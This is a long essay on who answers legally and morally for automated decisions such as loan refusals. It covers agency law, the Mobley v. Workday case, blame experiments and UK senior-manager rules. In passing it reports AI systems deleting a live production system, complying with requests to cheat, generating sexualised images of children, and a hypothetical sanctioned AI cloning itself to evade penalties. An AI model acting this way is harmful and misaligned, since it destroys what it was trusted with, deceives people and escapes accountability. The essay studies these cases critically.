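The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems can matter morally without being moral agents. In her account, a program gets its purpose from the people who design and use it and never forms an intention of its own. In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are property, and that if we treat them as persons we will hold the wrong party responsible. On this view, a lender that uses a model to refuse someone is as responsible for the refusal as if it had used a pocket calculator.

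Treating the system as a tool is simple for the borrower, who only has to know which lender refused her. It also works for software that runs with little supervision. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls such software an "agentic tool", because people still set its objectives and limits. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) adds that engineers call a program "autonomous" when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers who follow Kant use the word for the capacity to give oneself moral law. A company that blames a failure on its software's "autonomous behaviour" benefits from confusion between the two meanings, even though people decided how much independence the software would have.

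When the system is treated as a tool, it can be hard to decide who its user is. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding tool Kiro to fix a defect in a cloud service, and Kiro deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani regard this engineer as a moral crumple zone, since nobody could have intervened before the deletion was complete. The tool treatment is fair only if the "user" is the organisation that deployed the software, not the employee who happened to be closest to the failure.

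The main objection concerns the vendor. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that we usually hold the operator of an ordinary machine responsible if the machine worked as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer if it didn't. But nobody specifies the right answer for each loan applicant, so if a model refuses someone because she has just moved house, it is hard to say whether it malfunctioned. Holding the lender responsible for everything avoids this question, but a careless vendor then escapes liability unless the lender can recover its losses from the vendor, and vendors often disclaim liability in their licences.

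### A risky agent without intentions

Many laws make liability depend on what someone intended, and software doesn't have intentions the way people do. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could use this to escape liability. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model invents a criminal record for a politician, it makes no sense to ask what the model knew.

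Ayres and Balkin, law professors at Yale, propose two remedies. Courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a legal rule depends on what a human defendant knew or wanted, courts should instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. If the law already holds people to a stricter standard, that standard should apply to software too. Nobody should owe less care because they replaced a person with a program, so a platform couldn't reduce its duties to users by replacing its moderators with a classifier.

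Calling the system a legal agent is only an analogy. The program itself is not responsible for anything, but a company may be liable for what the program does on its behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering it to others when a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. If one company trains a general model, another adapts it and a third sells access to it, each can owe a duty that depends on its part in the work.

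The best argument for an objective standard is that it removes an advantage of using software without taking any freedom from the software. Ayres and Balkin think intent requirements exist mainly to protect human liberty, since people who fear a mistaken verdict may keep quiet about things worth saying. A program has no liberty to lose and can't fear a lawsuit, but the lender can. If courts presume that a program, but not a loan officer, intended every foreseeable disparity among applicants, a lender might keep a biased loan officer instead of switching to a less biased program.

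The main objection to a standard of reasonable care is that victims get nothing when everyone has been careful. In the earlier example, independent experts had certified the hiring system as free of bias, so the company could probably show that it acted reasonably, and the woman it rejected would bear the loss. Even when a lender has been careless, a borrower would need expert evidence to prove it, and that evidence would concern tests she has never seen.

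### Principals, agents and *Mobley v. Workday*

In law, an agency relationship begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The principal can then be liable for the agent's acts, which is why an employer has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work.

Software can't agree to anything, and the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The law can still bind people to what their programs do. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute that lets two parties' programs form a contract even if no individual reviewed its terms.

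The leading case on agency and automated decisions comes from hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. Mobley sued Workday under federal discrimination laws, and Workday replied that these laws don't cover a software vendor.

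Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday continue in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws Mobley sued under define an "employer" to include any agent of an employer, and she held that a company can be such an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let it reject candidates. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether they were.

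Judge Lin also explained why most software companies are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over 40, the spreadsheet company isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet has no part in choosing whom to hire. The same goes for the email provider that delivers the rejections. Mobley alleges that Workday's software does take part, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

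At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyers about an imaginary vendor whose product secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who don't know about the screening have not discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor isn't their agent, it seems that nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She later wrote that this was "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". Without the theory, companies could escape liability by saying they had handed hiring over to someone else, or to artificial intelligence.

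The legal agent in this theory is Workday, the company, not its software. Judge Lin did write that the law draws no distinction between delegating to an "automated agent" and to a human one. But she meant that it doesn't matter how Workday performs the function, and she concluded that Workday is the agent of its customers. This matters in practice because Workday, unlike its software, can hand over documents and pay damages. Agency law most often makes a principal liable for its agent, but here it makes the agent liable as well. The employers remain liable because they can't escape their duties by delegating them.

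Mobley's surviving claims rely on the effects test, which US lawyers also call disparate impact. Under it, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, without proof of intent. He has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice and prove that it caused the disparity. Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because precedent requires more than awareness that a policy harms a group. Ayres and Balkin's presumption might have saved those claims, since a vendor can often foresee that biased training data will lead to biased rejections.

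In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join an age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In March 2026 she confirmed that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, as HR Dive reported, but she dismissed some claims under California law. The plaintiffs revised those claims, and on June 22, 2026 she let the revised claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that an agent in California is directly liable for its own part in the hiring, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on its customers' liability.

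On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age discrimination group and to reject proposed classes that it says could include millions of applicants. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the software, so a court could decide only job by job whether Workday was anyone's agent. It also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

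These filings illustrate the main objection to relying on agency law, which is that the applicant has to prove who did what. A vendor can blame its customers' settings and the customers can blame the vendor's algorithm, while the applicant sees neither. In lending, a vendor whose software returns "decline" takes part in the decision much as Workday allegedly does. One that supplies a score and lets the lender set the cutoff could argue that it is more like the spreadsheet company. Vendors could therefore reduce their legal risk by making lenders set the cutoff, even if the scores affected applicants just as much. *Mobley* also depends on how employment laws define "employer", so a borrower would need to find similar wording in credit law.

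In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would apply attribution more widely. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate three issues that debates about AI personhood tend to confuse. Status concerns whether a system is a legal person, attribution concerns who the law considers to have acted, and governance covers liability, regulation and insurance. A court can attribute a program's conduct to its developer or deployer without giving the program any legal status. Gervais and Nay think this achieves the practical results that people want from personhood.

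### A person, or part of one

A company is a legal person although it isn't conscious. It can own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits, and some people have proposed a similar status for AI. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do, and they rejected its premise that victims could not otherwise prove liability. They added that a company, unlike a robot, has people who represent and direct it. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and by October 2020 the Parliament itself had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

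In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a more modest role for artificial agents. They argued that a program can be a source of moral harm if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct instructions and changes its own rules. In their view, we can hold such a program accountable by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it, even though it has no mental states and doesn't deserve blame. This is a sensible way to treat a faulty loan model, which the lender should switch off. But it uses "accountable" in a weaker sense than Bovens does, because a deleted program hasn't justified its decisions to anyone. Deleting it also doesn't give the borrower reasons or money.

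Leibo and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI system could make contracts without anyone believing it was conscious. Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim.

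Leibo and colleagues' best case for treating an AI as a person is a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there is no owner to sue, so a court might want the power to seize its money or shut it down. An ordinary loan refusal is different because the borrower knows who the lender is. They reply that known owners may also escape liability by arguing that they didn't control or foresee what their AI did. But a legislature can narrow that defence without making the AI a person. California's AB 316, for example, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, although they may still dispute whether they could have foreseen it.

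The comparison with ships also has a weakness. A ship is valuable and hard to copy, but if a court seizes a program, its owner may be able to run another copy the same afternoon. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system under sanctions might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as a "phoenix company" leaves its debts behind. Their suggestions include compulsory registration, permanent identities and deposits that a system would forfeit for bad conduct. These might work, but somebody would have to build and police the scheme.

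The main objection to personhood is that companies would use it to protect themselves. Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that artificial persons could become liability shields. A lender could use the law to launder responsibility by turning its model into a separate legal person, leaving it with very little money and telling refused borrowers to sue it.

Treating an AI system as a legal person also raises the question of who would speak for it. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons have existed for about two thousand years and have always acted through human officeholders. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers all have people whom a court can find, question and replace. An AI system reverses this arrangement because it can act without legal status and sometimes without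 an identifiable human in charge. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. A legislature could require each AI "person" to have a human guardian, but then the guardian would answer the borrower's questions.

Idaho passed a law ruling out legal personhood for AI systems in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from owning property or serving as company officers. In October 2026, according to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. The state laws remove one way of hiding that responsibility, but a lender in Idaho can still tell an applicant that the model declined her, and a ban on personhood doesn't by itself give her a claim against anyone.

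### One loan refusal under each treatment

Suppose a woman applies for a five-year car loan of $20,000 at 6%. Her credit record is good, but a vendor's model treats her recent house move as a sign of risk, and the lender refuses her. She borrows from another lender at 12% and pays about $3,500 more in interest. Borrowers have no general right to a loan, so suppose also that a statute entitles people to compensation when a lender refuses them for an irrelevant reason, and that it covers a lender's agents.

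| | Whom she sues | What she must prove | Who pays | Who must explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The lender | The lender used the model, the refusal was wrongful and it cost her money | The lender, which may try to recover the money from the vendor | The lender |
| Risky agent without intentions | The lender, the vendor or both | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her loss | Whoever was careless, or nobody if both were careful | Each defendant, about its own tests and precautions |
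| Agency law | The vendor, and the lender too if she wishes | The lender delegated part of the decision to the vendor, whose part was unlawful | The vendor, the lender or both | The vendor about its software, and the lender about why it delegated |
| AI "person" | The AI "person" | It refused her wrongfully and this cost her money | The AI's own fund or insurer, up to a limit | A human guardian, if the law requires one |

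A court could combine several of these treatments in one case by regarding the model as a tool, asking whether the lender took reasonable care with it, and treating the vendor as the lender's agent. The borrower would probably prefer to sue the lender under the tool treatment, because she wouldn't have to prove carelessness or work out who configured the software. This is hard on a lender that tested the model properly, but the lender makes money from thousands of these decisions and can spread the cost of a mistake across them, which a borrower with one car loan can't do.

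Agency law is most useful to a refused loan applicant when the lender is bankrupt or the model's vendor concealed a fault. It should let her sue the vendor without losing her claim against the lender, because only the lender can explain why it let the model decide whether she got a loan.

### When the AI "person" can't pay

Suppose the same model wrongly refuses 400 people, and each loses $3,500, for a total of $1.4 million. If the law makes the model a separate person and the lender gives it only $50,000, an equal division pays each borrower $125, less than 4% of the loss. If the court pays claims in the order they arrive, the first 14 borrowers recover everything, the fifteenth gets $1,000 and the other 385 get nothing. In both cases, the lender keeps whatever it earned by using the model.

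The limit would also discourage the lender from testing the model. Suppose a proper test costs $200,000 and would certainly find the fault, and the lender thinks there is a 20% chance of a fault like this one. If the lender is liable for all the losses, it can expect to pay an average of $280,000 in compensation for an untested model, so the test is worth paying for. If it can lose only the model's $50,000, the expected cost falls to $10,000, and the lender saves money by skipping the test.

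Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring AI agents to have registered capital or insurance. They call this a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave for doing business. Roman law limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund, so the arrangement protected owners as well as creditors. A modern version would have to specify whether victims can recover more than the fund holds.

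With insurance of at least $1.4 million, all 400 borrowers could recover their losses. An insurer that also saw a 20% risk would charge at least $280,000 to cover an untested model, so the lender would have a reason to test it if testing lowered the premium. But if the minimum were $500,000, each borrower would get only $1,250, and the insurer's expected cost would fall to $100,000, too little to make the test worthwhile. In this example, the cover has to exceed $1 million before testing saves the lender money.

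A capital requirement of $1.4 million would also cover payments to the borrowers, as long as the lender couldn't withdraw the money once complaints began. Regulators would have to estimate the largest likely loss in advance and raise the requirement if the lender started using the model on more people. Insurance ties up less money, but the policy might exclude discrimination claims, or the insurer might dispute them.

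Neither rule requires the AI to be a person. A legislature could make the lender itself buy the insurance and leave it liable for any losses above the policy limit. Borrowers would have some protection if the lender went bankrupt, and they could still question the people who chose the model.

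## How wording that makes the system an agent changes whom people blame

A refused borrower may have a good claim against the lender but never bring it because she blames the software. If she does sue, jurors may put some of the blame on the software, which has no money to pay her. The wording of the refusal could make both outcomes more likely. Freire and colleagues suggest that an active verb can lead readers to see its subject as acting on purpose, so "the AI declined your application" may sound like the AI's choice. They argue this from grammar and don't test it.

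In most experiments on blame, researchers tell some people that a machine did something harmful and others that a person did it, then compare whom they blame. The results are good evidence of how people see machines, but only indirect evidence of what would happen if a lender reworded its letters, because the experiments change who acted rather than how the act is described.

### Handing the task to a machine

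In 2017 the airline AirBerlin went bankrupt, and passengers noticed its rival Lufthansa was charging much more. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can hide behind them.

In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved ten picture puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would decide another participant's bonus. For some, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and said in advance what they would do in each case.

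When the answer was wrong, choosers who had relied on their own work received an average reward of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. In the group with a human agent, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people were more lenient toward choosers who had delegated to the algorithm, but not clearly more lenient toward those who had delegated to a person.

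This is weak evidence. The machine result only just passes the usual statistical test (p = 0.041), and it is one of four such comparisons. Feier and colleagues also report no direct test of whether the machine protected choosers more than a person did. The two benefits differ by about 35 cents. Participants also showed no clear preference for the machine as a way to avoid blame, since 56% delegated to it and 46% delegated to a person, a difference that could again be due to chance.

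Delegation may also change what people ask for in the first place. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls, paying one cent for each point reported. Anyone could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Among those who reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. The others had to let a program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

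| How the participant gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same percentages. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to ask for it explicitly. That explanation is plausible, but participants' answers about their moral feelings showed no clear pattern. The stakes were also small, with a maximum bonus of 60 cents.

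The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than the use of a machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for the same task, they weren't clearly more likely to ask an AI to cheat than to ask a person. The AI models of the time, such as GPT-4, complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did, but those models are now old.

The experiment measured only cheating, so it can't show whether anyone would escape blame for it. But it does suggest why lenders should have to write down their choices. A manager who sets a model to minimise losses never has to write "refuse people who have recently moved house", and can later say that nobody chose to refuse them.

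### Sharing a decision with a machine

In many organisations, software advises a person who makes the final decision. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) studied this with stories about bail, based on real defendants in Florida. In one survey, 200 Americans read about judges who followed advice from either an AI program or a human adviser. In another, 194 read about an AI program or a human judge that decided alone. Everyone saw four human cases and four AI cases, and rated eight kinds of responsibility on a seven-point scale.

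People blamed the AI and the human about equally, and saw no clear difference in who had caused the outcome or who should compensate the victims. But they considered the humans more responsible for the task itself, with more authority and more of the necessary skills. They wanted the AI to justify its decisions almost as much as they wanted a person to, and in the story where the AI decided alone, the difference was not significant. Participants could not assign blame to the court or to the company that made the program, so the surveys can't show whether blaming the AI reduced the blame on either.

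Advice from software can reduce the blame on the person who takes it. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes experiments on racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed. The reduction was about as large as with a human adviser, even though participants expected the AI to be less accurate. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports only the direction of the effect.

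The experiments most relevant to lenders had the opposite result. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. In one, 302 people imagined assessing loans at a bank alongside either an AI system or a colleague, then learning that an audit had found their team had discriminated against applicants. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100.

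On average they gave themselves 48 points when they worked with the AI and 41 when they worked with a colleague. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.24. It is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Observers showed the same pattern in another of the experiments, giving an employee called Jo 64 points when Jo's partner was an AI and 55 when it was a colleague (*d* = 0.40). Across the four experiments, working with an AI added 7 to 14 points to the human's share.

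Nyilasy and colleagues did not publish their plans in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but the same effect appeared in every experiment. A bigger problem is that the slider let participants divide responsibility only between the two team members, so the bank that bought the AI and the vendor that built it got none. Even so, the result should worry anyone in the position of the junior analyst who had 72 seconds to approve each refusal, because people may give them more of the blame when their partner is a machine.

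These findings conflict less with MIT's than they first appear to. MIT's participants compared a person who had AI input with one who didn't, and any input gives people someone or something else to blame. In the lending experiments there was always a partner, and a machine took less of the blame than a colleague did. Some conflict remains, because MIT found that an AI adviser reduced responsibility about as much as a human one did.

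### Anger at a biased algorithm

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described a company that hired almost no women for technical jobs because whoever screened the applications gave women lower ratings. They told some participants that the screener was an algorithm and others that it was a human resources specialist. Participants rated their outrage at the discrimination from 0 to 100. Among the 770 people in the analysis, the average was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human (*d* = 0.42).

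The first 240 participants showed no clear difference, so the researchers recruited more. This can make a false positive more likely, but they registered the extension and the result held after a statistical correction. They also repeated the comparison in five other experiments about race, age or gender, and found less outrage at the algorithm every time. The effect was smallest in the largest of these, which had 1,503 people in the UK (*d* = 0.26). The difference is probably real but fairly small.

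Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, which statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the organisation responsible or legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. A company whose software discriminates may therefore face less anger than one whose staff do, even if it rejects the same people. It also gets less credit when its software reduces inequality.

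One of the same researchers later co-wrote a conference poster with the opposite finding about prejudice. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies with 1,252 people, who saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had discriminated in the same way. The poster carries less weight than eight published studies, but it suggests that how people judge an algorithm's motives depends on details of the story that nobody has yet identified.

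### When jurors learn that the AI can't be at fault

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a lawsuit. In this preregistered study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. Each participant judged two of four cases, dividing 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. The participants then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

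At first, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting business files and put no separate blame on the company behind it. But after the AI had been ruled out as a target of blame, another participant said, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

Many participants did not move all of the AI's share to the company. In one case, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaks it. Three participants began with the same division of fault but changed it in different ways:

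| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One put more on the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

These changes affect how much money the victim gets. If the leak cost the author $100,000 and the law reduces compensation by the author's share of the fault, raising that share from 10% to 25% lowers the compensation by $15,000. In states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, the author would get nothing in every one of these cases.

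In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user got a noticeably larger share of the blame. The figure falls to 27% if increasing everyone's share in proportion counts as neutral. American courts often increase shares this way when one of several wrongdoers is bankrupt. But the higher figure seems the better guide for a lender's own software, because the software is part of the lender's operation, not a separate wrongdoer with no money.

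The experiment had no control group that answered the same question twice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. None of the cases concerned a loan, and real jurors discuss a case together before deciding. The result still shows a danger in merely ruling out the AI as a culprit, because people may not blame the company instead.

Nguyen and colleagues also told participants how their answers would affect the money each party paid or received. This rarely changed the outcome. Only about 4% of judgments crossed a threshold that mattered under the rule the participant had just learned, compared with 2% in a group that had not learned of the thresholds.

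### Why the machine sometimes takes the blame

The experiments asked different questions and gave people different targets to blame, which explains some of the conflict.

| | Comparison | Who could receive blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Doing a task or delegating it, after a failure | The person who chose | More leniency after delegating to a machine, but not to a person |
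| Lima and colleagues | AI or human in bail decisions | The AI or the human | Similar blame |
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | Biased decision with or without AI input | The human decision-maker | Less responsibility with AI input |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Bank employee paired with an AI or a colleague | The employee and the partner | More responsibility for the employee paired with an AI |
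| Bigman and colleagues | Discrimination by an algorithm or a person | The company, in some of the studies | Less outrage and less responsibility for the company |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Fault before and after excluding the AI | The victim, company, user and, at first, the AI | Some of the AI's share often went to the victim or user |

Perceived control explains part of the rest. In the lending experiment that measured it, participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than the employee, which accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points the employee received. Software that appears freer might take more blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes stories in which a person and an AI carried out a hack, one giving the instructions and the other doing the hacking. In the versions with medium agency, participants put more blame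 on whichever did the hacking, human or AI.

A lender that gives a software agent a general goal is in the instructor's position. If it also tells customers that the agent "independently assessed" them, it exaggerates the agent's independence, the quality that seems to attract blame. This is the best reason to think that agent wording matters, although it combines results from different experiments.

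It is less clear that people blame software because they see a mind in it. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI they use every day gave the AI on trial only slightly more fault, and the correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 could be due to chance. Perceived mind also did not explain the results of the lending experiment that measured it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about a farm fertiliser that polluted groundwater. The manager of the fields was an employee, a company or a robot. People's judgments of wrongness depended most on whether the manager knew about the pollution, and knowledge made a similar difference for all three.

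Seeing too little mind in software can also protect a company. Bigman and colleagues' participants were less angry because they doubted that an algorithm could be prejudiced. Replacing "our AI decided" with "an automated process determined" therefore makes a lender's wording little more honest. The new phrase sounds less human, but it still leaves out the lender and may make the refusal sound more objective.

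Explanations seem to direct blame towards people. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed the developer and the user of an AI system more when it gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but they didn't blame the AI more. If this holds for lending, telling applicants clearly why the lender refused them will help them see that people chose the rule.

Who profits might also affect blame, but these experiments provide little evidence about it. Feier and colleagues' participants gained nothing from the task they delegated, whereas a lender earns money from its model. Nguyen and colleagues cite older research in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, so people may be less forgiving of a bank than of a fellow student.

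### Grok's apology

In early January 2026, news organisations reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for producing a sexualised image of young girls. Grok generated the apology after a user of the social network X asked for one, and it generated a defiant refusal to apologise when another user asked for that. Journalists who asked xAI for comment received an automated reply attacking the press.

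The headlines made it sound as though the responsible party had come forward, but nobody at xAI had yet explained why the system could produce such images. X then warned that it would treat people who used Grok to make illegal content as if they had uploaded it. That rule is reasonable for those users, but it doesn't address the company's decision to release an image tool that would comply with such requests.

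### Making the organisation the subject

A lender that writes "the AI declined your application" could instead write "We declined your application after using software to estimate your risk of default," followed by its estimate and its limit, as in the earlier example. This wording presents the software as something the lender used and makes the lender the subject of every verb that describes a decision.

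"Our system flagged your post" also leaves out what happened to the post. If the platform removed it automatically, it could write, "We removed your post under our rule against threats. We let software remove posts under this rule, and nobody here read yours first." If an employee did read the post, the platform should say so, but it should not name that employee as the one who decided, since the lending experiments suggest that people already assign too much responsibility to whoever works beside the machine.

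The evidence for these changes varies in strength. Bigman and colleagues provide the best-replicated evidence that crediting a decision to an algorithm softens people's reactions, though the effect was modest and their scenarios were about hiring. Nguyen and colleagues provide moderate support for naming the organisation instead of only removing the mention of the AI. Feier and colleagues provide weak support, and Köbis and colleagues' results don't bear on the wording. None of these experiments gave people the same refusal in two different wordings and asked whom they blamed.

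The new sentences are worth using anyway because they are more accurate. A lender or regulator could test them cheaply by showing each version to a random half of a group and asking who was responsible for the refusal. If the effect were as small as in Bigman and colleagues' British sample, they would need about 230 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

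## Naming who must answer and keeping the records they need

A lender that writes "We declined your application" tells the borrower which organisation to question, but not who there can explain the 8% limit or whether anyone kept the evidence. If a rule doesn't settle these matters in advance, the parties will settle them after something goes wrong, when each has a reason to blame someone else, as Workday is now doing in *Mobley* by pointing to its customers' settings.

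Naming someone early also changes what they do. An executive who knows that she will have to explain next year's refusals can ask the vendor for version records while the lender is still negotiating the price. Once she has signed the contract, she has less leverage, and if nobody saved the old model, a court order cannot recover it.

Firms also have a commercial reason to name who must answer. In July 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of AI in retail finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, Mills found that if a firm can't tell who bears a loss caused by an outside AI agent, it will probably make the customer confirm every step, which defeats the purpose of delegating.

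### The lender, the vendor or an executive

The simplest rule holds only the deployer responsible. Better Markets (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, recommended this to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. Under its proposal, the institution that owns the customer relationship would be responsible for what it deploys, even if a vendor built the software. As with the tool treatment, the borrower only needs to know who refused her.

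This rule is weak when many lenders share a vendor. Suppose 50 lenders use the same model, and eight people at each lender complain that they were refused a loan soon after moving house. Each lender may put its eight complaints down to chance. The vendor could spot the pattern across all 400, but nobody complains to the vendor.

A rule that names both parties would give the vendor a reason to look. But if both owe the borrower the same explanation, the vendor may explain only the score and the lender only the cutoff. It would be better for the lender to answer to the borrower for the whole decision, and for the vendor to owe the lender and the regulator its evidence, including any pattern across its customers. Who pays compensation is a separate question of liability.

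A rule can also make a named senior manager at the lender personally accountable. A company may treat fines as a business expense, since its shareholders pay them. Mills argued that personal accountability could stop firms from treating penalties as "a priced risk rather than a constraint".

The manager could become another moral crumple zone, with no more control than the junior analyst. So the rule should require that the named person can change the cutoff, suspend the model and see the complaints. An opinion piece in American Banker suggests testing whether a bank could tell a regulator which individual is accountable for each of its AI agents "without making a phone call first".

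When a lender names a manager to answer for automated loan refusals, the lender should still have to answer for them too. Managers change jobs, and a borrower shouldn't have to track down a former manager.

### Senior managers in the UK

British financial firms already work under a rule of this kind. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a government consultation response, explains that the regime began in 2016, after the financial crisis left little confidence in oversight of the industry. Its main feature, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), is that named individuals are responsible for regulated activities and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows in advance whom to ask if something goes wrong.

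To hold the manager liable for a breach, the regulator must show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity involved, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that job could reasonably be expected to take.

A case that didn't involve AI suggests what this means for a manager who relies on a vendor. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform supplied by a sister company, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that a credit model works is in much the same position.

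It is less clear which steps are reasonable when software makes the decision, and this was the main dispute in 2026. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) put the question to the regulators. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the committee said the regulators were doing too little about the risks of AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

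The Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA replied in April. The Bank rejected the charge that it was waiting to see what happened, and the Treasury disputed that the framework was ineffective, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). The FCA pointed to its 2024 update on how the existing rules apply to AI, which Regulation Tomorrow summarises.

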